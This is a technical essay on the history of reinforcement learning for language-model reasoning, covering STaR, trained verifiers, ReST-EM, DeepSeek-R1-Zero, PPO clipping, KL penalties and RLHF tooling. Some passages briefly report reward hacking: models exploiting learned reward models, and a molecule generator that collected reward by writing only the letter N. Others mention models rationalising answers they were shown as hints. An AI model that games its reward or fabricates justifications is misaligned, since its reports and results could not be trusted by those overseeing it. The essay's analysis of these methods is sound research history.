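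With 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, Go has about 10^360 possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. But size alone can't explain the failure of search on language, because theorem provers face an unlimited choice of tactics and still benefit from search. They have a checker that rejects invalid steps immediately and confirms each subgoal as soon as it is proved. In ordinary written reasoning, a program can check a final numerical answer but usually not the individual steps leading to it.

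Microsoft's rStar-Math, from the same month, supports this explanation. Xinyu Guan and colleagues had small models write each step of a solution together with Python code, and discarded steps whose code failed to run. Over four rounds, they used tree search to find good solutions and trained the models on them. With this training and search at test time, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 58.8 to 90.0 percent. Running the code is a much weaker check than Lean's, because code that runs can still be wrong, but it gave the search some information before the final answer.

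Reasoning models may also have less need for an external search tree because they can search within their own text, abandoning one approach and trying another. Training on final answers rewards this when it leads to a correct answer. The search is less systematic than AlphaGo's, but it needs no separate value network and no fixed division into steps.

Opponents were easier to replace, because mathematics and programming already had large collections of problems, and developers could select the ones a model solved only some of the time. Self-play becomes more useful when these collections run out or become too easy, which helps explain why interest in it returned once RLVR was working.

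Reasoning models therefore took fewer of their methods from game research than the comparison with AlphaGo Zero suggests. Researchers were already using the gradient estimator and the outcome reward for text by 2015, and R1-Zero doesn't use two of AlphaGo Zero's central techniques, self-play and training the network to imitate a search. Games did provide strong evidence that a network can surpass its human examples by training on outcomes. From 2020, work on theorem proving then showed that a language model could improve by learning from its own verified proofs.

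## Training on generated reasoning that reaches the right answer

When RLVR trains a model on mathematics, the model can write anything before its answer and earns a reward only if the answer is right. The translation, captioning and query systems of the 2010s had no free-form text of this kind, because their rewards applied to the whole output.

### Written steps and trained verifiers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) measured how much writing out a solution before the answer helps a model solve problems. The OpenAI team built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that each take two to eight steps, with human-written solutions. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 20.6 percent of problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, but 5.2 percent after fine-tuning to give the answer directly. A Transformer does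 a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps gives it more computation and a record of its intermediate results.

Imitating solutions had limits, though. By extrapolation, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems this way, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3. They therefore trained a second network to recognize correct solutions:

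1. Fine-tune a model on the human-written solutions for two passes through the data.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. Label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
4. Train another model to predict that label after every token.
5. For a new problem, generate 100 solutions and submit the one that the second model rates most likely to be correct.

Cobbe and colleagues called the second model a verifier. It can only estimate whether a solution is correct, but unlike an answer checker, it doesn't need to be given the answer. With its help, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose as the verifier was given more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier would rate highly.

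This verifier has the same form as an RLHF reward model, a language model that outputs a score, but its labels came from final answers rather than human preferences. The paper cites a storytelling system that ranked its outputs using human preferences, but not the RLHF work of Christiano, Ziegler or Stiennon. John Schulman, the first author of PPO, was a coauthor. The paper used the verifier only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

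### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own successful reasoning. They treated the reasoning as a hidden variable, something that affects the answer but is missing from the training data, which contain only questions and answers. If r is the reasoning, the probability that the model gives answer y to question x is a sum over every text it could write first:

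p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. It reaches that answer through correct reasoning with probability 0.10 and through mistakes that cancel out with probability 0.05, so it answers 77 with probability 0.15.

Nobody can add up all the possible texts, but the log-derivative step turns the gradient of the success rate into an average over samples:

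∇J = average of (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × ∇log p(r, y | x)

Sampling solutions, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them is REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. REINFORCE multiplies each sample's gradient by its reward, so a sample with a wrong answer contributes nothing to the update, and one with a right answer contributes the same gradient as it would in supervised fine-tuning.

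Without a baseline, failed samples contribute nothing to training, so wrong solutions lose probability only because right ones gain it. Filtering also differs from REINFORCE after the first step, because it keeps fine-tuning on the old samples instead of drawing new ones from the updated model.

The filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck. If fine-tuning reproduced the kept solutions perfectly, the model in the example would always answer 77, but a third of its solutions would still contain the cancelling mistakes. As with spurious programs, training can weed out lucky methods only if they fail on other problems.

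### STaR and its hints

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, started from the base model GPT-J. The procedure was:

1. Show the model about ten questions with written reasoning and answers, followed by a new question.
2. Let it write its reasoning and an answer greedily, and keep the text if the answer is right.
3. For each question it got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, keep it but remove the hint.
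4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the kept texts.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

With plain filtering, the model learns nothing from problems it can't yet solve. The hints help by letting it sample reasoning given both the question and the answer, p(r | x, y), so texts that reach the answer are much more common. But the model may just make up a justification for an answer it has already seen.

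One round of training with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1 percent to 32 percent. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on numbers of a given length until it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR got 89.5 percent of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps.

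Zelikman and colleagues also tested STaR on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations.

| Method, all with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0 percent scored by a version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large that was fine-tuned to answer directly. The hints helped little on GSM8K, where they accounted for only 0.5 percent of the training problems.

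Some of the kept reasoning was poor, since even a guess on CommonsenseQA is right about 20 percent of the time. Some explanations only asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked about. Sampling more randomly, in the hope of finding more solutions, made the model worse because more right answers then came from wrong reasoning. GPT-2 was too weak for the method to get started, even on arithmetic.

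RLHF had no obvious influence on STaR. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration and cite the theorem-proving work of Polu and colleagues. They cite no RLHF papers and mention PPO only as an example of an algorithm that takes several steps on the same batch. Crowdworkers ranked some of the explanations, but only to evaluate them after training.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

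Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by luck, so an obvious alternative is to grade each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, compared this approach, called process feedback, with outcome feedback, which judges only the final answer.

Outcome feedback was enough to make wrong answers rare, and it needed fewer labels than process feedback. Making reasoning errors rare as well required process feedback or an approximation of it. The paper recommends outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise, as in education, where the steps may matter as much as the answer.

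The process labels were a form of human feedback, but they recorded whether a step was correct rather than which of two answers a person preferred. The reinforcement learning was a form of expert iteration, not PPO.

DeepSeek later tried process rewards and gave them up. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge automatically whether a step is right. A learned judge also makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes extra resources. A process reward model could still help pick the best of several finished answers, much as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did.

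### From filtering to a full policy gradient

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a loop like STaR's, without the hints, to mathematics and programming. Its name for the method, ReST-EM, refers to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique for models with hidden variables. The technique rests on an inequality. If π(r) is the probability of a piece of reasoning and p is the total probability of all reasoning that reaches the right answer, then:

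log p ≥ Σ q(r) × log(π(r) / q(r))

Here q can be any set of weights that adds up to 1 and covers only successful reasoning. The expectation step picks the weights that make the two sides equal, q(r) = π(r) / p. Sampling and filtering produce solutions in those proportions. In the example with the primes, the weights are two-thirds for the sound working and one-third for the cancelling mistakes. The maximization step changes the model to raise the right-hand side, which amounts to fine-tuning on the kept solutions. If both steps were exact, no round could lower p for that problem.

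This method maximizes log p, where p is the probability that the model reaches the right answer, as maximum marginal likelihood training does for queries. REINFORCE maximizes p. In practice, the difference depends on how many correct solutions the software keeps for each problem. If it keeps them all, problems that the model usually solves dominate the training data, as they do in REINFORCE. If it keeps the same number for each solved problem, hard problems count for more.

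ReST-EM improved performance significantly with little compute compared with pretraining, without harming performance on other tasks. However, too much training led to overfitting, and a gap remained between the model's accuracy in one attempt and its pass@k. The method also needs a reward function and a moderately large set of problems, which people have to collect. Its rewards for mathematics and code didn't use human preferences, and it replaced RLHF's optimizer with ordinary fine-tuning.

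Both STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong solutions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a successor, V-STaR, that used the wrong solutions to train a verifier. This improved accuracy on common code and mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 17 percent. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that filtering outputs and imitating those that remain tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning in text generation, particularly on reasoning.

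*ReFT* (2024) replaced the filter with standard reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), the model first learns from written solutions in a supervised warm-up, then trains with PPO on the same questions, with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct. The model tries several lines of reasoning for each question, and training now discourages reasoning that leads to wrong answers. ReFT outperformed supervised fine-tuning on three datasets with two different starting models, without extra questions.

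ReFT used RLVR ten months before the Tülu 3 report introduced the term. It needed no human preferences, but it used PPO, the algorithm that RLHF had made standard for language models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek also removed the supervised warm-up, training R1-Zero by applying verifiable rewards directly to a base model. This makes R1-Zero the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether reasoning models need human feedback. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

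A short prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It gave no advice on how to reason. According to the *Nature* supplement, the reasoning problems comprised:

- 26,000 mathematics problems;
- 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix;
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions;
- 15,000 logic problems.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

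The reward added two equally weighted scores, one for correctness and one for using the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* also considers human preferences an imperfect basis for rewards because they are subjective.

DeepSeek used GRPO with a very small KL penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed changes to the policy but, unlike the usual KL penalty in RLHF, didn't keep it close to the base model.

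*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the training run. Accuracy reached 86.7 percent when the model answered each problem 16 times and its most common answer was scored. Human competitors averaged 37.8 percent. On the hardest of five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

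The reinforcement learning run cost about $202,000 at typical chip rental prices. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the underlying model at around $6 million, so the run cost about 3 percent as much.

The model's answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Part of the growth depended on DeepSeek doubling the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

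DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. An intermediate version of the model interrupted its solution to one algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and began to check its work from the start. These counts are weaker evidence of increased reflection than they appear, because longer answers contain more words of every kind and the list included "but" and "however".

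The results also depended on model size. DeepSeek had first tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method brought substantial gains only once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

### Why R1 needed more stages

R1-Zero was a strong problem solver but a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did badly on writing and open-ended questions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 46.6 percent, below the 58.6 percent of the base model. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, starting again from the base model:

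1. Fine-tune on thousands of worked solutions in a readable, conversational style. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and human annotators and DeepSeek's chat model, DeepSeek-V3, helped to rewrite them.
2. Apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards again, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. Fine-tune on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning samples that had passed a correctness filter, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
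4. Apply reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge general helpfulness.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 and the start of R1's training | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
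| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first stage lowered R1's AIME score by nearly 19 points, which the later stages recovered. The finished model scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1 percent) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8 percent). The extra stages mostly made the model easier to use and had little effect on its mathematical reasoning.

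Even R1's preference stage relied less on people than classic RLHF does, because DeepSeek-V3 rather than human raters judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness model. But DeepSeek-V3 had gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so R1 as a whole still depended on earlier chat models.

### How independent R1-Zero was

R1-Zero used no preference data, but human-feedback research could still have influenced it through its optimizer or its pretraining text.

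The optimizer, GRPO, descends from PPO, but the parts specific to PPO seem to have mattered little. The supplement compares the two algorithms on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much the critic's predictions replace the actual reward. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common value of 0.95, but nearly caught up at 1.0, where the advantage is just the final reward minus the critic's baseline. PPO therefore worked best when it most resembled REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

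DeepSeek also changed some RLHF defaults that were obstacles to long reasoning. It loosened PPO's clipping. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, an output could become up to 11 times as likely before clipping took effect, and DeepSeek reports that lower limits could hurt performance. Another default, a KL penalty on every token, may discourage long answers because the penalties add up. GRPO puts the penalty elsewhere in the objective.

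The pretraining text is harder to assess. Since late 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot answers online, many with step-by-step explanations. A base model trained on them can pick up habits that RLHF helped to create, even if its developers never use RLHF. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It also says it did not deliberately add synthetic text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

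Some outsiders suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately copied ChatGPT. iAfrica reports that DeepSeek-V3 appeared to identify itself as ChatGPT, and that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had linked DeepSeek to distillation. In *Why DeepSeek's New AI Model Thinks It's ChatGPT* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that a model accidentally trained on ChatGPT's outputs would not necessarily produce text resembling OpenAI's customized messages. Tech.co's *Study: DeepSeek Could Be Training on OpenAI's Output* reports that the company Copyleaks found 74.2 percent of DeepSeek's text stylistically similar to ChatGPT's.

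This evidence concerns DeepSeek's finished chat models, which could have picked up ChatGPT's style during fine-tuning. R1-Zero skipped that stage, so the evidence has little direct bearing on it. The training data for R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI previewed o1. If that date is right, the base model could have learned from ordinary chatbot answers but not from o1's.

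DeepSeek ran a separate test to rule out o1's influence. It applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, it scored 18.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that o1's outputs weren't necessary. But DeepSeek gives no score for the base model before training, so the size of the gain is unclear. Qwen2-Math's training text could also have included answers from earlier chatbots.

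Some self-correction was probably present before the reinforcement learning began. Zichen Liu and colleagues, in the paper that proposed Dr. GRPO, found that V3-Base already produced passages like R1-Zero's "aha moment". DeepSeek partly agrees, saying that V3-Base had seen a large amount of written reasoning in its mathematical and programming data, which let it generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. So R1-Zero's training probably made existing self-correction more frequent and more useful.

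People also wrote down and corrected their reasoning long before chatbots did. GPT-J came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, yet STaR raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 3.1 to 10.7 percent. Learning from self-generated reasoning therefore doesn't require chatbot text, although such text may have contributed to R1-Zero's much longer solutions.

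## What human-feedback research supplied and what could replace it

R1-Zero learned without human preferences, but it used a variant of PPO and a KL penalty, both of which most language-model developers had learned from RLHF. This explains how the two methods reached reasoning models, but it doesn't show whether they could have arrived without RLHF. Better evidence on that question is who used each method first and how well verifiable-reward training works without that method.

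### PPO and the clipped ratio

REINFORCE makes one update from each batch of samples and then discards the batch, because its gradient formula holds only for samples from the current policy. This is wasteful when samples are hard to collect. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to make several updates per batch, but they found that repeating the ordinary step often made changes large enough to ruin the policy.

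PPO therefore keeps track of how far each action's probability has moved since the software drew the sample:

ratio = π_new(action) / π_old(action)

It then maximizes the average of this quantity:

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a model sampled a token with probability 0.10 and the token has a positive advantage. Updates can raise its probability to 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient until the next batch. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08.

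Taking the minimum of the two terms lets the objective correct an update that moved a probability the wrong way. If the token's probability has fallen to 0.05 despite its positive advantage, the ratio is 0.5. The unclipped term is then smaller, so maximizing the objective still raises the probability.

At the first update on a batch, the old and new policies are the same, so every probability ratio is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π. PPO's first step is therefore a REINFORCE step that uses PPO's advantage estimates, and clipping can affect only the later steps.

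Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, without text or human judgments. On seven robot tasks, they scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than random. PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, though an older method, ACER, more often finished with the better policy.

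Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to pretrained language models with few changes. They used an existing implementation, kept most of its default settings, and trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two million texts that the model generated, with four passes over each batch. RLHF's contribution was to show that a robotics algorithm worked on a large pretrained Transformer. That was useful to know, but translation researchers had already trained Transformers with REINFORCE in 2018.

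Experiments have given conflicting results on whether language models need the clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5 percent of the loss in their RLHF runs, and that turning it off helped slightly, if anything. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that clipping did matter when training on mathematics with an answer checker. Their method trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Adding the ratio to this method improved the results with clipping but worsened them without it.

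The disagreement may come from how far the policy moves between batches. Ahmadian and colleagues describe their updates as close to the case of one update per batch, where clipping does nothing. Xiong and colleagues suspect that clipping is rare but prevents a few very large updates. A developer could avoid the problem by generating new samples for every update, which takes more computation. TRPO, published in 2015, is another substitute. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate TRPO's strict limit on policy changes with less computation.

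### The KL penalty

The KL penalty also limits change, but over a whole training run. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here ρ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely as under ρ, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the text's reward falls by 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

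Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and keeps the text coherent and on topic when people judge only its style. The penalty is hard to drop when the reward is learned, and Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial in RLHF because models lose coherence without it.

The reward R has an exact optimum, which helps explain why the penalty suits RLHF better than RLVR:

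best π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the odds of a right answer can grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

| Success rate before training | Best possible with β = 1 | Best possible with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

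Even a mild penalty can therefore stop a model from mastering problems that it almost never solved before. The benefit of the penalty is that training raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the model keeps its original mix of solutions. Rad and colleagues calculated that without the penalty, GRPO gradually settles on whichever correct approach was most common at the start.

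The penalty came to RLHF from music. Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, who trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and 63 percent of its notes belonged to stretches of excessive repetition. The researchers then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, while maximizing:

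average reward / c − KL divergence from the original network

Multiplying this by c gives the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, with β = c. Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and listeners significantly preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules. It learned to collect reward by writing only the letter N, or long chains of carbon atoms, until the researchers added penalties for both. This is reward hacking with a programmed reward, so the problem the KL penalty addresses isn't specific to human feedback.

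They used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, rather than a policy gradient. But the penalty doesn't depend on that choice. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that they trace to work from 2007. One of the coauthors was Dzmitry Bahdanau, who had led the actor-critic work on translation that same year. A researcher training translation models with rewards could easily have known about the penalty without RLHF.

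Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but theirs was based on the distance from the previous policy and was tested as a substitute for clipping. The penalty's best score on the robot tasks was 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that standard PPO implementations typically leave out an explicit KL penalty, and its own PPO runs on reasoning tasks have none.

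Many other reasoning recipes have dropped the KL penalty. The best-known is in *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on the GRPO variant of the same name. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long reasoning has to diverge far from the initial model, so the penalty is unnecessary. The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B without it, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from near zero to 50 percent. DeepSeek's method had reached 47 percent with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

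This shows that a strong result doesn't require the penalty, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty helps. Ordinary GRPO, the team's starting point, scored 30 percent, and the report attributes the other 20 points to changes in clipping, sampling, and the treatment of long answers. For example, raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 added about 2 points.

The KL penalty is optional in RLVR. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing it, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trains with a DAPO objective that has no KL term. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* keeps a penalty on distance from the frozen starting model, as does *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) with both PPO and GRPO.

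### Reward models

The reward model belongs most clearly to human-feedback research, and RLVR uses a checker instead. But a checker can't replace human judgment on questions of style. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to continue stories in a positive tone using 5,000 human comparisons, and another using an automatic sentiment classifier. People preferred the text from the model trained on human comparisons 77 percent of the time. The classifier had learned from product reviews, so it was a poor guide to what fiction readers would find positive.

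Human judgments have their own weaknesses. In the same study, models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

Skill at checkable problems also transfers poorly to conversation. Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model based on human preferences to train models to reason before answering ordinary requests. These models scored on average 10 to 25 points higher in chat and creative writing than several reasoning models built for mathematics. Without reward models, developers could probably have built strong problem solvers, but not assistants as pleasant to use as today's.

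### Ratings for translations

Reward models also had a possible substitute in translation research on learning from users' ratings, which took place at about the same time as Christiano and colleagues' work and largely separately from it. In what translation researchers called the bandit setting, a system translates a sentence and receives a score for that one translation, without seeing a reference translation. Julia Kreutzer and Khanh Nguyen each led a 2017 paper that trained neural translation models this way. Nguyen's group simulated the users. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it added several kinds of error to BLEU scores to make them resemble human ratings. A 2018 paper led by Kreutzer used real human evaluations as rewards.

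Later experiments by Kiegeland and Kreutzer show that a translation model can improve from scores alone. The model made its largest gains without seeing the reference translations used to compute the scores, and it gained nothing from training on its own translations without scores.

They also note that minimum risk training is less suited to human raters because it needs several translations of every sentence. Paying a person to rate four or sixteen versions soon becomes expensive, whereas an answer checker can mark them at almost no cost. This helps explain why the translation researchers used a running average of past rewards as their baseline, while RLVR could easily adopt group averages.

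This work only partly belongs to human-feedback research. It has the same purpose and sometimes uses the same kind of data, but it began separately. Kiegeland and Kreutzer trace it to a 2016 paper by Artem Sokolov and colleagues, a year before Christiano and colleagues published. So even if OpenAI had never applied human comparisons to GPT-2, researchers would have had a way to train text generators on human judgments. The bandit papers did not use a pretrained language model, though, and scoring a translation is easier than judging an answer to an arbitrary request.

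### Instruction-tuned starting models

InstructGPT and its successors gave later researchers models that followed instructions, kept to a requested format and stopped when they had finished. Reinforcement learning is easier to start from such a model, because a checker can find its answers and more of them earn a reward.

How much this helps depends on the task. Bhaskar and colleagues used GRPO with a reward model to train from three starting points. The scores are averages over three chat benchmarks, one of which allows negative scores.

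| Starting point | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| Base model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Official instruction-tuned model, with the same fine-tuning | 44.0 | 39.2 |

The small set of examples added 20 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. Using a full instruction-tuned model added another 9 for Llama and 5 for Qwen. The examples came from Google's Gemini, so even the result in the middle row depended on a finished chat model.

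Reinforcement learning on mathematics can work starting from a base model. R1-Zero and DAPO both started from one, and Xiong and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 24 percent to 56 percent. None of these models had gone through a separate stage of RLHF or supervised fine-tuning on chat data before the run, although chatbot answers in their pretraining text may have helped.

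Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised model is also older than RLHF. MIXER did this for translation, and CodeRL did it for programming, using human-written solutions. Worked solutions to mathematics problems, like those in GSM8K, could have taught a model the format of an answer without anyone ranking outputs.

Chat models also help prepare problems. The DAPO team asked a language model to rewrite problems so that each answer was a whole number, which is easier to check. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c. The resulting set had 17,000 problems. The chat model saved labor but wasn't essential, because people could have done the rewriting, or the team could have collected only problems with whole-number answers.

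### Training software

Reinforcement learning on a language model alternates between generating text and training on it, and the two use hardware differently. To generate text, the model runs once for every token, and each run reads all of its parameters from memory. Fast generation software therefore processes many answers in parallel and stores intermediate results for reuse. Training handles all the tokens of a finished answer at once but needs much more memory per parameter. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the running averages kept by AdamW, the usual optimizer, add another 256 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

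The best way to spread the model across many chips therefore differs between training and generation. After every round of training, the software has to move the new parameters into the layout that generation uses, fast enough to keep expensive chips from sitting idle. Each round of the DAPO run generated 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens and then made 16 updates. According to the DAPO report, a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes, because the rest of the system has to wait for them.

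Developers built the main open-source tools for this work with RLHF in mind. These tools include Hugging Face's TRL, OpenRLHF, and verl. Verl is the software behind the 2024 paper *HybridFlow*, whose subtitle describes it as an RLHF framework. RLVR researchers then reused these tools, which was easy because only the reward had to change. The DAPO team, the UloRL team, and Xiong and colleagues all used verl.

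RLVR needed fewer models in memory than these tools supported, since GRPO with an answer checker and no KL penalty keeps only the policy. But it needed to generate much longer texts. Ziegler and colleagues generated 24 tokens per text in their style experiments, while a reasoning model may write thousands.

Game researchers had solved part of the problem years earlier. In PPO's original design, several copies of the policy collect experience in parallel, and the policy then trains on that experience in several passes. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, described in 2019, ran PPO on a very large scale, with some machines playing while others trained the network.

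But the networks that played games were small enough to copy whole from one machine to another. In the robot experiments by Schulman and colleagues, the policy had two hidden layers of 64 units. Game systems had shown how to schedule the two jobs, but not how to keep rearranging a model too large for one chip. Human-feedback teams were among the first who needed to do that.

We can't test how long others would have taken to write the same software, but nothing in it depends on human preferences, and anyone who wanted to train a large model on test results would have faced the same problem. Fast generation would have been available anyway, because companies need it to serve language models to users. The software probably saved RLVR researchers more time than any other practical help from RLHF, but a team with enough engineers could have replaced it.

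### The old method on modern models

In the OLMo-2 experiments described earlier, the modern method failed on weak models. Applying an old method to modern models tests whether reasoning models needed the algorithms that came through RLHF.

Ahmadian and colleagues did this within RLHF. They trained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using REINFORCE with the average of all past rewards as the baseline. This combination goes back to Williams in 1992. The table shows how often GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred each model's output to a reference.

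| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

REINFORCE, the older method, beat PPO every time. The largest gap, in the Llama dialogue test, may be due more to one bad PPO run than to the algorithm, since PPO's replies averaged only 17 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE. The result for summaries doesn't have that problem, and REINFORCE was still slightly ahead.

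They attribute this to the starting model. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but they had mostly started from weak or random networks. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts nearly all of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples, and the gradients they produce, vary much less. PPO's critic reduces noise but adds some bias, and the bias outweighs the benefit when there is little noise to reduce. The reward fell steadily as Ahmadian and colleagues made PPO rely more on its critic, and DeepSeek later found much the same on mathematics.

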